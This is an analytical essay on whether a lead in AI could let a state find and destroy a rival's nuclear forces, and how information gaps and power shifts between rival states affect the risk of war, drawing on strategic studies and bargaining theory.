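A state can't gain a decisive strategic advantage while its rivals can still destroy its cities, however fast it puts better models into service. Some writers think a large enough AI lead could remove this ability by letting the leader find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival fires them. Others think a nuclear power that takes reasonable care of its weapons will always keep enough to retaliate.

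### What a disarming strike would need

Strategists call an attack that destroys an opponent's entire nuclear arsenal a "splendid first strike". Against Russia or China, the attacker would have to succeed at four tasks almost simultaneously:

1. Find and destroy every missile submarine at sea.
2. Find and destroy every mobile launcher, a truck that carries a nuclear missile from one hiding place to the next.
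3. Destroy the missiles in silos before they leave. This is hard against a state that practises launch on warning, which means firing back as soon as its satellites and radars report an attack, before any warhead lands.
4. Stop the missiles that survive.

The mix of nuclear forces differs from state to state. Britain relies on submarines alone, and the United States has no mobile launchers because the public would probably not tolerate nuclear missiles on highways.

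An attacker could partly make up for failure at one task by doing better at another. With good missile defences, it could tolerate missing a few launchers. It might also try to cut the enemy's command network so that the order to retaliate never reached the crews. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, wrote an article on AI and nuclear deterrence for *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and discussed it in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command networks, and also the hardest to assess. According to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the US government has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 and on Venezuela in January 2026. But neither country had nuclear weapons,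 and nuclear command networks are probably among the best protected in the world. The American network has more than 150 separate systems.

Retaliation may not require an order. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation automatically if its leaders were dead. A successful cyberattack would therefore be more likely to gain the attacker time than to remove the need for the other tasks.

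### The case that hiding places are disappearing

The argument that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy predates today's AI models. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology is undermining the main ways states protect their arsenals, which are putting missiles in hardened silos, hiding them, and having so many that some will survive.

Silos have become more vulnerable mainly because warheads are more accurate. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017, according to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, Lieber and Press's summary of their own article. Suppose an attacker aims two such warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead succeeds or fails independently. The attack would have destroyed about 34 silos in 1985 and would destroy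 about 198 with the later accuracy, though it would destroy the missiles only if they were still inside.

Lieber and Press are more cautious about hidden forces. They note that the hunt for Iraq's Scuds failed in 1991, but that by 2017 the United States had radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and could process and send the data faster. They conclude that hiding has become harder, but they still call finding mobile missiles a major challenge. They expect powerful states to be able to keep their arsenals safe, and weaker states with fewer weapons to struggle.

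Lieber and Press also conclude that nuclear arms cuts could make a first strike more tempting. If two states agree to cut their nuclear weapons but keep improving their satellites, conventional missiles and submarine-hunting forces, each has fewer targets to destroy and better tools for destroying them. Lieber and Press therefore advise the United States not to reduce its arsenal and to improve its ability to attack other states' arsenals.

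Their strongest evidence is the accuracy figures, but we can learn little from these about the effect of a lead in AI. American warheads became this accurate without such a lead, and a 90% chance of destroying a target can't rise much. AI matters more for attacking submarines and mobile launchers, because the attacker has to find them before accuracy helps.

### How the United States followed Soviet submarines

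The best evidence that a state can find such forces comes from the Cold War. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argue that American intelligence was good at tracking missile submarines, which most analysts at the time assumed were practically invisible. They argue that it also had important successes against mobile missiles on land. The US Navy listened for submarines with underwater microphones, some in fixed networks and others towed behind ships, and intercepted the submarines' radio signals. Later the United States used satellites and drones to map the movements of mobile missiles.

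Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, quotes Long and Green's main claim, that this intelligence was "far better than most knowledgeable experts have believed". He admires the research, but expects opponents to object that it relies heavily on words such as "likely" and "could have" when describing what the programmes achieved. Long and Green themselves warn readers not to mistake their claims for stronger ones. Lieber and Press write more bluntly that during parts of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on deployment.

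Geography and poor Soviet engineering helped the Americans. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones, and many had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. According to USS Nautilus' *Cold War Cat and Mouse Part III*, the Soviet navy set back the American effort in 1972 by sending out a submarine whose missiles could fly 4,210 nautical miles. From then on, the newest Soviet submarines could threaten American cities from waters near the Soviet Union.

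*The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) describes how the US Navy responded in the 1980s with a strategy that explicitly targeted Soviet missile submarines, to put pressure on the Kremlin in a crisis or early in a war. But the Soviets had learned how exposed their submarines were, partly from John Walker, an American naval communications specialist who sold them secrets until 1985, and they began to build much quieter ones.

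This history suggests that submarines are not inherently safe. Better intelligence let the United States expose forces that most experts considered invulnerable, and the Soviets needed years to find out and respond. But Winter-Levy points out that the Americans never tracked the submarines well enough for a splendid first strike, which would also have required destroying all the nuclear forces on land. The American advantage also shrank once the Soviets understood it.

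### What AI could add

A state with better AI could learn more from the data it already collects. To look for submarines, a model could combine faint traces from sonar, magnetic sensors and radar satellites with intercepted messages and reports from spies. To look for mobile launchers, it could train on the many published pictures of them, some taken at military parades, and then search far more satellite images than analysts can. If the search reduced the area where a launcher might be to a hundredth of its original size, the attacker would need about a hundredth as many weapons to cover it.

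Submarines are harder to find, and Winter-Levy gives several reasons that don't depend on how capable the searcher's AI is. Submarines have tens of millions of square miles of ocean to hide in, and radar can't penetrate seawater. Sound travels further, but the water distorts it, and growing ship traffic is making the oceans louder while submarines become quieter. Nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they have sometimes collided with each other. A better model can recognise a faint sound in a noisy recording only if a microphone picked it up, so the state leading in AI would need far more sensors, some of them in waters where the rival could destroy them.

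AI might make those sensors affordable. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that the tasks of a disarming strike have always been physically possible but too expensive at the necessary scale. He expects AI to do most of the engineering, testing and paperwork that make military hardware costly. A state far ahead in AI could then build large numbers of surveillance satellites, underwater drones and missile interceptors, while its rival still paid the old prices for new missiles. More accurate missiles could also carry much smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks this might reduce deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands and weaken a leader's moral inhibitions about ordering one.

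His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel out each dollar the other spends. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the state that builds missiles wins easily. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the state that builds interceptors would win.

But that would be a hundredfold cut, and Pimpale forecasts only about a tenfold one by the mid-2030s. That would bring the interceptor's price down to $1 million, the same as the missile's. If the leader needed two interceptors for each missile, or had to fire at cheap decoys as well, the follower would still have the advantage. A much richer leader might still win by outspending its rival.

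Even a tenfold cut in costs would be hard to achieve. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and development took 28% to 48% of spending, administration and sales about 21%, and the direct cost of what they sold 31% to 51%. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. For a tenfold cut, AI would also have to remove some 70% to 80% of the direct costs, which include materials, welding and assembly. Some of that is possible, because the price of a bought component includes its maker's own research. For example, Pimpale mentions an instrument that measures which way a satellite is pointing, which can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand.

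Such forces would also take time to build. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that a state would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient AI lead, though he calls his analysis qualitative because much of the relevant information is secret. A follower seven months behind would have equally good AI well over a year before even a two-year programme finished. The leader would therefore need a much longer lead than the United States had in 2026. Pimpale thinks such a lead could arise if companies guarded their secrets better and AI began to speed up its own development.

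Pruet and colleagues consider a more extreme case as a thought experiment. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster, so that by 2040 the field has advanced as far as it otherwise would have in a century. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines, which have to stay hidden for decades. Before the last of them goes on its first patrol, submarine detection would already be 50 years ahead of what planners would have expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

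The thought experiment shows why a navy should worry about rapid progress, since it can't replace its hulls as quickly as an enemy can improve its software, but not that a tenfold acceleration is likely. Researchers have to test new sensors at sea, and AI can't make a trial voyage much shorter. If such trials take up a fifth of research time, the research can become only five times faster, even if AI does everything else instantly. Pimpale similarly expects military research in general to become limited by the speed of experiments.

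The new science could also help protect submarines. Stefanick (2025) argues that the technologies for finding an enemy's missile submarines can protect one's own, and that protection will very probably improve faster than detection. He expects these submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. At ten times the normal pace, 20 years of progress would take two, so if only the leader's research speeds up, his forecast is less reassuring. If the follower has similar AI, its submarines should become harder to find as the leader's detection improves.

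### One missed submarine

A disarming strike can destroy almost every target and still fail. Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and the state with the lead in AI has a 95% chance of finding and destroying any given submarine and a 99% chance for any given launcher. If the outcomes are independent, it has about a 60% chance of destroying all ten submarines (0.95^10), a 37% chance of destroying all 100 launchers (0.99^100), and a 22% chance of destroying everything (0.60 × 0.37).

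On average, this strike would destroy more than 98% of the 110 targets, but there would be an almost four-in-five chance that at least one survived to retaliate. To have a 99% chance of destroying them all, the leading state would need to reduce its chance of failure against each target to about 1 in 11,000.

A small arsenal is much more exposed than a large one, as the table shows for mobile launchers.

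| Number of launchers | Chance of destroying all, at 95% each | Chance of destroying all, at 99% each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 300 | Almost none | 5% |

An AI lead could therefore threaten a state such as North Korea long before it threatened Russia. Even at the better odds, a president who ordered the strike against ten launchers would be accepting a 10% chance of a nuclear explosion in an American, South Korean or Japanese city.

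In reality the outcomes would not be independent. Suppose the leader finds submarines with a single new method, which has a 95% chance of working against all ten and a 5% chance of working against none. Each submarine still faces a 95% chance of destruction, but the chance of destroying all ten is also 95%, up from 60%. The average number of survivors is still half a submarine, but the strike fails less often, and when it fails, all ten survive.

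This matters for AI because one model might interpret the data from every sensor. A flaw in that model, or a trick that the rival had discovered, would then affect the whole search. The 22% figure is too low if outcomes are correlated in this way, but the leader would have to be sure that the shared method worked. If it thought there was a one in ten chance that the rival had secretly found a way to defeat the method, it could not put its own chance of success above 90%.

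Even very effective missile defence would leave the leader with a substantial risk of retaliation. Suppose the leader could stop 99% of incoming warheads, far better than any existing system could do against a large attack. This would almost remove the danger from a surviving launcher with one warhead. But a missile submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, and the chance of stopping all 200 would be 13%. In the example with ten submarines and 100 launchers, the leader's chance of escaping all retaliation would rise from 22% to about 64%, and most of the remaining risk would come from the submarines.

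Actual plans for missile defence are more modest. Winter-Levy mentions an American system under discussion that might cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years. He thinks it might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought about whether a strike has to be perfect to be worthwhile. Most academic specialists think that if even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the result would be so terrible that destroying the rest would hardly matter. The other school, which has long influenced American policy, aims at "damage limitation". Its members think losing 20 cities would be far worse than losing two, and that a president who could limit the damage could make more credible threats.

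Losing 20 cities is obviously worse than losing two, as the second school says, but for the state leading in AI to have a decisive advantage, its government would have to be willing to risk the smaller loss to get what it was demanding. James Fearon, a political scientist, compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which the two sides bid with the risk of nuclear war. The state that cares more can win even if it is much weaker. A government that expected to lose two cities instead of 20 might bid higher over Taiwan, for example, but a rival that was fighting for its survival would probably still outbid it.

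### An attack that nobody can rehearse

Fearon gives the fullest argument against a disarming strike in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). His definition of AGI includes systems far more intelligent than people, so his argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. He objects to debates in which one side can assume AI has any power they can imagine, and asks instead what even a superhuman system would struggle to do.

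He mainly argues that such a system could not establish whether the strike would work. Air traffic control is also very complex, but its operators learn from millions of flights, whereas a disarming strike would happen only once. It would combine thousands of uncertain steps, many of which would depend on machines and people doing exactly what the planners expected. A simulation could include only the enemy countermeasures that its designers knew about. Winter-Levy adds that an attacker couldn't test its malware on the enemy's real command network, because the test might look like the start of a war. Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to risk the country on a claim that nobody could test in advance.

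Fearon is right about the whole operation, but the leading state could test important parts of it. Suppose a system reports the position of every enemy submarine each day, and the navy confirms all the positions for 300 days. If the results are independent from day to day, the chance that the system will miss a submarine on any given day is probably below 1%. The US Navy must have learned a lot this way when it trailed Soviet submarines. A president might find such a record persuasive. But it would not show whether the leading state could destroy all the submarines within minutes, or what they would do in a war, when their crews could use decoys and routes they had never revealed.

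Many of a follower's possible responses are cheap and simple. It can hang netting over roads, build decoys or drive its launchers faster. Fearon suggests separating nuclear command systems completely from outside networks and using random codes printed on paper, which no hacker could reach. He also mentions a colleague's idea that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies couldn't follow. None of these measures requires good AI, though some would take years.

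A state could also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. Fearon thinks a state that lost confidence in its missiles might even hide weapons inside its rival's territory in advance. He notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before using them to attack airfields. To be sure of escaping retaliation, the state leading in AI would have to rule out all such methods, including any it had not thought of.

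These countermeasures only help a state that adopts them in time. Winter-Levy considers the critical question to be how quickly the threatened state adapts compared with how quickly AI progress turns into a usable advantage. If the leader had to build thousands of satellites and interceptors, its rival would see them and have years to respond. If the leader only found a better way to read the data from existing sensors, its rival might see nothing. Winter-Levy thinks this could open a "window of vulnerability", a period in which a state's forces are exposed and it doesn't know it.

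The most dangerous possibility is therefore that American or Chinese sensors already record enough to locate a rival's hidden forces, and only the ability to interpret the data is missing. Fearon's list of countermeasures is less reassuring in this case, because the rival wouldn't know that it needed them. Nobody without access to the secret data can say whether this is close to true. The physics of the oceans makes it unlikely for submarines, but it is more plausible for missile trucks on roads. Finding the trucks would not be enough to disarm a state that also has missile submarines.

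A leader with such a window might also decide not to use it. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to American leaders' belief that the public would not accept an attack, and partly to their wish to avoid another war. This precedent is somewhat reassuring, but it is a single case, and the United States then had few bombs and no quick way to deliver them.

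### A strike that a rival fears might work

The threatened state can't observe the leading state's chances of success. In the example above, the leading state might know it had only a 22% chance of destroying everything and never consider an attack. Its rival would see new satellites and underwater drones and hear speeches about decisive superiority, so it might put the chance at 80%. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, argues that what leaders believe about AI matters more for stability than what AI can actually do.

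The leading state would find it hard to correct its rival's mistaken belief that it could find the rival's submarines. To prove that it couldn't, it would have to reveal what its sensors can and can't detect, and the rival could use that information to hide better. A denial without proof would be worthless, because a state that had found the submarines would deny it too. Some officials might not want to correct the belief, because damage limitation can make threats more credible, as its supporters believe it does, only if the rival thinks it might work.

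Pimpale expects such fears to change rivals' behavior, including the size of their arsenals and their reliance on launch on warning, well before the leader finishes building anything. Fearon doubts that improved odds would lead a government to plan a nuclear attack in peacetime. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side suspects that the other may fire first. A government that expects peace to continue has a strong reason not to attack if the chance of retaliation is 78%. But if it becomes convinced that its enemy is about to launch everything, a strike that would destroy 98% of the enemy's weapons may look better than waiting.

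## Does knowing more than the enemy make war more or less likely?

A state that knows more than its rival has a better chance of winning a war, so it may be more willing to start one. But it may also learn what the rival would concede without a fight. To see which effect is stronger, political scientists treat war as a failed negotiation and ask how each side's knowledge changes the bargaining.

### Why war needs an explanation

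*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes two states that want the same thing, such as a territory worth 1 in total. If they fight, the first state wins all of it with probability *p*. The war also causes losses of *a* to the first state and *b* to the second, in the same units as the territory. War is therefore worth *p* − *a* to the first state and 1 − *p* − *b* to the second. Any division that gives the first state more than *p* − *a* but less than *p* + *b* is better for both than fighting.

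In Fearon's illustration, two people can agree how to split $100, or each pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both are better off with any split that gives each at least $31.

A good chance of victory therefore can't by itself explain a war, because the stronger side should be able to get a large share without fighting. The model leaves out leaders who like to gamble, who don't suffer war's losses themselves, or who misread the evidence. Fearon set these cases aside to ask why even sensible governments might fight, and he found two convincing reasons, both of which an AI lead could affect. Governments may have private information and an incentive to lie about it, or they may face a commitment problem, in which one side can't credibly promise to keep to a deal.

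Governments can't just ask each other what they would fight for, because they have an incentive to lie. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. This was true, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had written three days earlier that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia would have said the same thing if it had been bluffing. If the Germans could have read what Russian ministers told each other in private, they might have believed the warning.

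### What the leader gains from knowing

Suppose a state that leads in AI would win a war over the territory with probability 0.6 and suffer losses equal to 0.1 of the territory's value, so that war is worth 0.5 to it. The follower is equally likely to be tough, with losses of only 0.05, or reluctant, with losses of 0.30, and only the follower knows which it is. The leader demands a share of the territory, and the follower either accepts or fights. War is worth 0.35 to a tough follower, which will accept any demand up to 0.65, and 0.10 to a reluctant follower, which will accept any demand up to 0.90.

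The leader can demand 0.65 without risking war. If it demands 0.90, it gets 0.90 half the time and a war worth 0.5 the other half, for an average of 0.70. So it does best to demand 0.90, although this leads to war half the time. If it knew how much war would hurt the follower, it would demand 0.65 from a tough follower and 0.90 from a reluctant one. There would be no war, and the leader would get 0.775 on average.

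The leader gets all of this gain. A tough follower gets 0.35 whether it fights or accepts the smaller demand, and a reluctant follower gets 0.10 in either case. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains that the side making the offer keeps whatever the two sides save by not fighting.

The leader's knowledge can even hurt the follower if ignorance would have made the leader cautious. Suppose the follower is 75% likely to be tough. Demanding 0.90 would now bring the leader only 0.60 on average, so it makes the safer demand of 0.65, and a reluctant follower keeps 0.35. If the leader knew the follower was reluctant, it would demand 0.90 and leave the follower only 0.10. There is no war in either case, but the leader's better intelligence reduces the follower's share by more than two thirds. A follower therefore has good reason to hide from the leader's surveillance even when that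 surveillance makes war less likely.

The model gives the odds of war but can't predict which crises will end in one. In the first example, the leader knows equally little about each follower and so makes the same demand every time, but the result is peace with one follower and war with another. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

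### A fairly good report can be worse than none

Intelligence is rarely perfect. *Arms, Intelligence, and War* (2012), by the political scientists Philip Arena and Scott Wolford, uses a formal model to argue that gathering intelligence can make war more likely. This could happen, for example, with the leader that plays safe because its follower is 75% likely to be tough.

Suppose the leader's AI now classifies the follower as tough or reluctant, and is right 80% of the time. When it classifies the follower as reluctant, the chance that the follower is tough falls from 75% to 43%. Demanding 0.90 is the better choice whenever that chance is below 62.5%, so the leader now demands 0.90. In 15% of all cases (0.75 × 0.2), the AI classifies a tough follower as reluctant, and the leader and follower go to war. Without the AI's classification, there would have been no war. The leader is still right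 to use it, because it raises the leader's average result from 0.65 to 0.68.

| Accuracy of the leader's reports | Risk of war if the follower is 50% likely to be tough | Risk of war if it is 75% likely to be tough |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 50% | 0% |
| 65% | 18% | 26% |
| 80% | 10% | 15% |
| 95% | 3% | 4% |
| Perfect | 0% | 0% |

Whether a modest intelligence gain from AI is dangerous depends on how the leading state would have behaved without it. If the state would have gambled anyway, every improvement in its intelligence makes war less likely. If it would have been cautious, war becomes much more likely once its intelligence is just good enough to act on, and further improvements then reduce the risk. Nuclear powers have mostly been cautious with each other, so the cautious case (the right-hand column) may fit them better.

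The leader may also trust its AI too much. Suppose the follower is 75% likely to be tough and the reports are right only 60% of the time. A leader that knew this would ignore the reports. But a leader that believed they were right 95% of the time would demand 0.90 after every "reluctant" report, and the risk of war would be 30%. Its average result would be 0.64, slightly worse than with no AI.

Crises are too rare to reveal such a mistake in advance. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that officials may come to rely on AI too much, including in crises. The follower could also plant evidence that it is tough, and if it were in fact reluctant to fight, a successful deception would let it keep a larger share of what is in dispute.

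### Secrets that lose their value when shown

A state might prevent a war by showing its rival how strong it is, but this doesn't work if the rival could use what it learns to remove the advantage. In 1904 Russia refused to compromise with Japan over Korea and Manchuria because it was sure Japan was too weak to attack. Japan's chief of staff thought his country had an even chance if it struck at once. As Fearon describes, Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and knew better than any European power how far its own army had improved. The Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply announced this, and explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. Japan attacked that February and won the war the following year.

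The same could happen with access to a computer network. Suppose the leader's hackers have secretly entered the follower's air-defence system, which raises the leader's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.8. War is now worth 0.7 to the leader. The follower is tough and doesn't know about the hackers, so it refuses any demand above 0.65, which is less than the leader expects from war. If the leader could prove that it had access and still keep it, the follower would accept demands up to 0.85. But once the follower knew, it would repair the system, and the leader could again get at most 0.65 by bargaining. The leader therefore does better by keeping the secret and fighting.

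No deal is possible in this example because the two states' estimates of the leader's chance of winning differ by 0.2, while the combined cost of war is only 0.15. AI could make such disagreements larger. Rendall and colleagues note that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. They also warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already broken into its networks, so both sides would expect to win.

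States sometimes reveal secret capabilities. *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), by Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long, argues that the decision to reveal one depends on how unique it is and how the rival is likely to react. A state loses less by revealing a capability if it has other ways of doing the same thing, or if its rival can't easily respond. By this logic, a state should almost never reveal a break-in that relies on a single software flaw, because the rival could repair the flaw within days. It could more safely reveal a network of radar satellites, because the rival could not make its launchers invisible to radar that quickly.

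*Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) is more optimistic about such signals, finding that soldiers and leaders have found many ways to reveal their strength credibly without sacrificing much. A state could do this with the general quality of its AI, for example by letting foreign experts watch a model find flaws in software that neither side uses for defence. But the rival would still not learn what the model had found in the rival's own networks, which may matter more in a war.

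### A rival that will be stronger next year

Better information doesn't solve a commitment problem, because both sides may agree about everything and still fight. Suppose two governments dispute a territory that yields 1 a year, and both value each year's yield 10% less than the previous year's, which makes the whole territory worth 10. War destroys a tenth of that value. The state leading in AI would win a war today with probability 0.4, but both governments know that new AI will raise this to 0.7 next year and keep it there.

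If the follower fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 = 5.4. If it waits, it can at most keep the whole territory this year, which is worth 1. From next year the leader could get 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 a year by fighting, so it won't accept less. That leaves the follower at most 0.37 a year, which is worth 3.33 today. Waiting therefore brings the follower at most 4.33, so it fights. Both states would have preferred a permanent split of 0.4 to the leader and 0.6 to the follower, but the leader would break that agreement next year. A declining state in this position fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, and Fearon stresses that it need not expect an attack.

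According to Powell, when governments care about the future almost as much as the present, the weakening state fights if Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the rise in the other side's chance of winning from one period to the next, and *d* is the fraction of the value at stake that war destroys. If war destroys 10%, a sudden rise of more than 11 percentage points is enough, and if it destroys 25%, the rise must be more than 33 points. If war destroys half or more, no rise is enough.

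This suggests why a nuclear power might tolerate a rival's growing strength, since a nuclear war would destroy far more than half of most things worth fighting over. But the condition assumes that a war next year would be as destructive as a war today. Suppose a war now would destroy half the value, but next year the leader's AI would let it disarm the follower, win with probability 0.9 and destroy only a tenth. If the follower fights now, it gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 a year. If it waits, the leader can secure 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which leaves the follower 0.19. The follower therefore has a reason to fight now, perhaps by attacking the leader's AI programme.

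The speed of the change matters as much as its size. In the example where war destroys a tenth, the follower need not fight if the leader's chance of winning rises steadily from 0.4 to 0.7 over ten years, because the leader can make up for the follower's later losses by leaving it a larger share in the early years. Most shifts in power are gradual because factories, ships and trained officers take years to produce. A gain in information could be much more sudden. If a new model can locate a rival's missile launchers in satellite pictures the leader already has, the balance may change within weeks.

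But a follower can't react to a shift it doesn't foresee, so an AI breakthrough that the leader keeps completely secret creates no commitment problem, although it may still lead to war through the disagreement about relative strength described above. Announcing a breakthrough in advance reduces that disagreement but gives the follower time to attack. Even if the leader announces nothing, the follower may attack because it expects a breakthrough that never comes.

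A related problem arises when an advantage works only in a surprise attack. Suppose the leader wins with probability 0.7 if it attacks first, but 0.5 if the follower does. Their costs are still 0.1 and 0.05. Attacking first is then worth 0.6 to the leader and 0.45 to the follower. These add up to 1.05, which is more than the whole territory, so no division can satisfy both. Fearon compares such states to two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. He doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes a war by itself, since even in July 1914, governments did not worry about striking first until late in the crisis. But the advantage leaves fewer deals that both sides would keep, which makes ignorance and distrust more dangerous.

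### The warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine

In the autumn of 2021 American intelligence agencies concluded that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. CIA director William Burns flew to Moscow in November to tell Russian officials that the United States knew about the plan. In December American officials told reporters that it involved up to 175,000 troops. In early February 2022 they said that Russia was preparing a film of a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext. On 18 February President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade, and the invasion began six days later.

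Few governments have known as much about a rival's plans as the United States knew about Russia's before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, or published as much of what they knew, but the war still happened. One reason is that the warnings contained nothing that would have changed Putin's mind about the likely result. He seems to have expected a quick victory because he underestimated how hard Ukraine would fight. The Americans had excellent information about what Russia intended to do, but they couldn't correct him about how the invasion would go, because many of their own analysts expected Kyiv to fall within days.

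The Americans also had to prove what they knew without revealing how they knew it. France and Germany doubted that Russia would invade, and many officials remembered the false American claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003. In January 2022 President Volodymyr Zelensky complained that the warnings were spreading panic in Ukraine. Even allies could not easily check the evidence, and a rival would have had much more reason to suspect a trick.

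Complete knowledge on both sides would not necessarily have produced a deal either. Russia wanted NATO to rule out Ukrainian membership and withdraw forces from eastern Europe, and neither Ukraine nor NATO could be sure that Russia would stop there. Powell describes a similar problem in 1939. Britain had made a series of concessions while unsure what Hitler wanted, and it became more willing to fight as it learned more. In late August Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. In such cases a government may choose war because it has learned that no acceptable peace would last.

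The American warnings still spoiled Russia's pretexts, gave allies time to prepare sanctions, and helped Ukraine move some aircraft and air defences before the first missiles arrived. One failure also does not show that warnings never prevent wars, because historians may never hear of a plan that an attacker dropped because its target had found out.

### Is ambiguity the real danger?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that uncertainty about AI is a greater threat to the world than AI itself. In "Racing Toward Clarity", her chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she writes that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states can only guess what their rivals have. Datasets, code and private computing clusters are much harder to observe than missiles. She expects this period to last 15 to 30 years unless development speeds up, and concludes that a faster and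 more open race could make the world safer.

Kreps also expects AGI to reduce misunderstandings once it exists. Governments and companies could build separate simulators with common rules for inputs and results, and use them to estimate how a rival would interpret a blockade or new sanctions. She thinks AI's tendency toward sameness, which people often complain about in writing, would be useful in a crisis because rivals whose models gave similar forecasts would be less likely to misread each other.

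Good evidence supports her starting point. The former officials whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed were deeply uncertain about what AI would be able to do, and none claimed they could predict its effects. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, said that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. Two governments that believe different claims of this kind could easily disagree by more than the cost of a war.

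But ambiguity can also keep the peace. The leader that was 75% sure its follower was tough demanded little because it wasn't certain, and an uncertain report was enough to make it reckless. Doubt about whether a disarming strike would work also discourages states from trying one. Kreps notes that the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when each knew little about the other. The later Cold War was calmer, but by then both sides also had forces that could survive a first strike, so better information may explain little of the change.

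Shared simulators would depend on information supplied by states. A government that wanted to seem tougher or more capable than it was would have the same reason to supply false information as to mislead a diplomat. Kreps acknowledges that a state that shares information while its rival stays secretive may put itself at a disadvantage, and that authoritarian states may prefer secrecy. She suggests starting with small steps that each side can verify, such as tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring data centres' electricity use. She also warns that governments might treat a shared system's output as neutral truth, in which case one flawed assumption could mislead both sides.

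Her proposal to move faster is harder to defend. If two states agree completely that one of them will soon be much stronger, the other may attack for that reason. A faster race would shorten the period of ambiguity, but it would also compress the same change in power into fewer years, and Powell's model predicts war when power shifts rapidly. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI might help governments make binding commitments. This would address the problem directly, but nobody has yet shown how it would work between nuclear powers.

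Miles Brundage, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, sees speed itself as the danger because it tempts companies and governments to neglect safety. Two years before he wrote, companies sometimes held back finished models for many months, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks. He admits that better testing methods may explain some of the change. But a government that receives a model after a few days of testing knows less about when it fails, so a faster race could make a leader overconfident enough to demand too much.

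The case for openness is stronger when it does not come with extra speed. If states could observe each other's computing power and test results, they would be less likely to overestimate or overlook a rival's lead. They would learn how good the rival's models were, but not what the rival had learned by using them.

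## How might rivals respond to a lead they fear, and what could reassure them?

A state that trails in AI and fears for its safety can try to catch up, build more nuclear weapons, hide them better, or prepare to launch them sooner. It can also sabotage or attack the leader's AI projects. Its choice will depend on what its government believes about the leader's AI, because it can't see inside the leader's data centres. For the same reason, the leader will find it hard to reassure its rival.

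### Catching up

The mildest response is to follow closely behind the leader. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that China's leaders may have no interest in stopping American AI. They could let American companies pay for the early research, steal the results, and expect to use AI better than the Americans do. Attacking those companies would then be counterproductive. China's leaders might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company.

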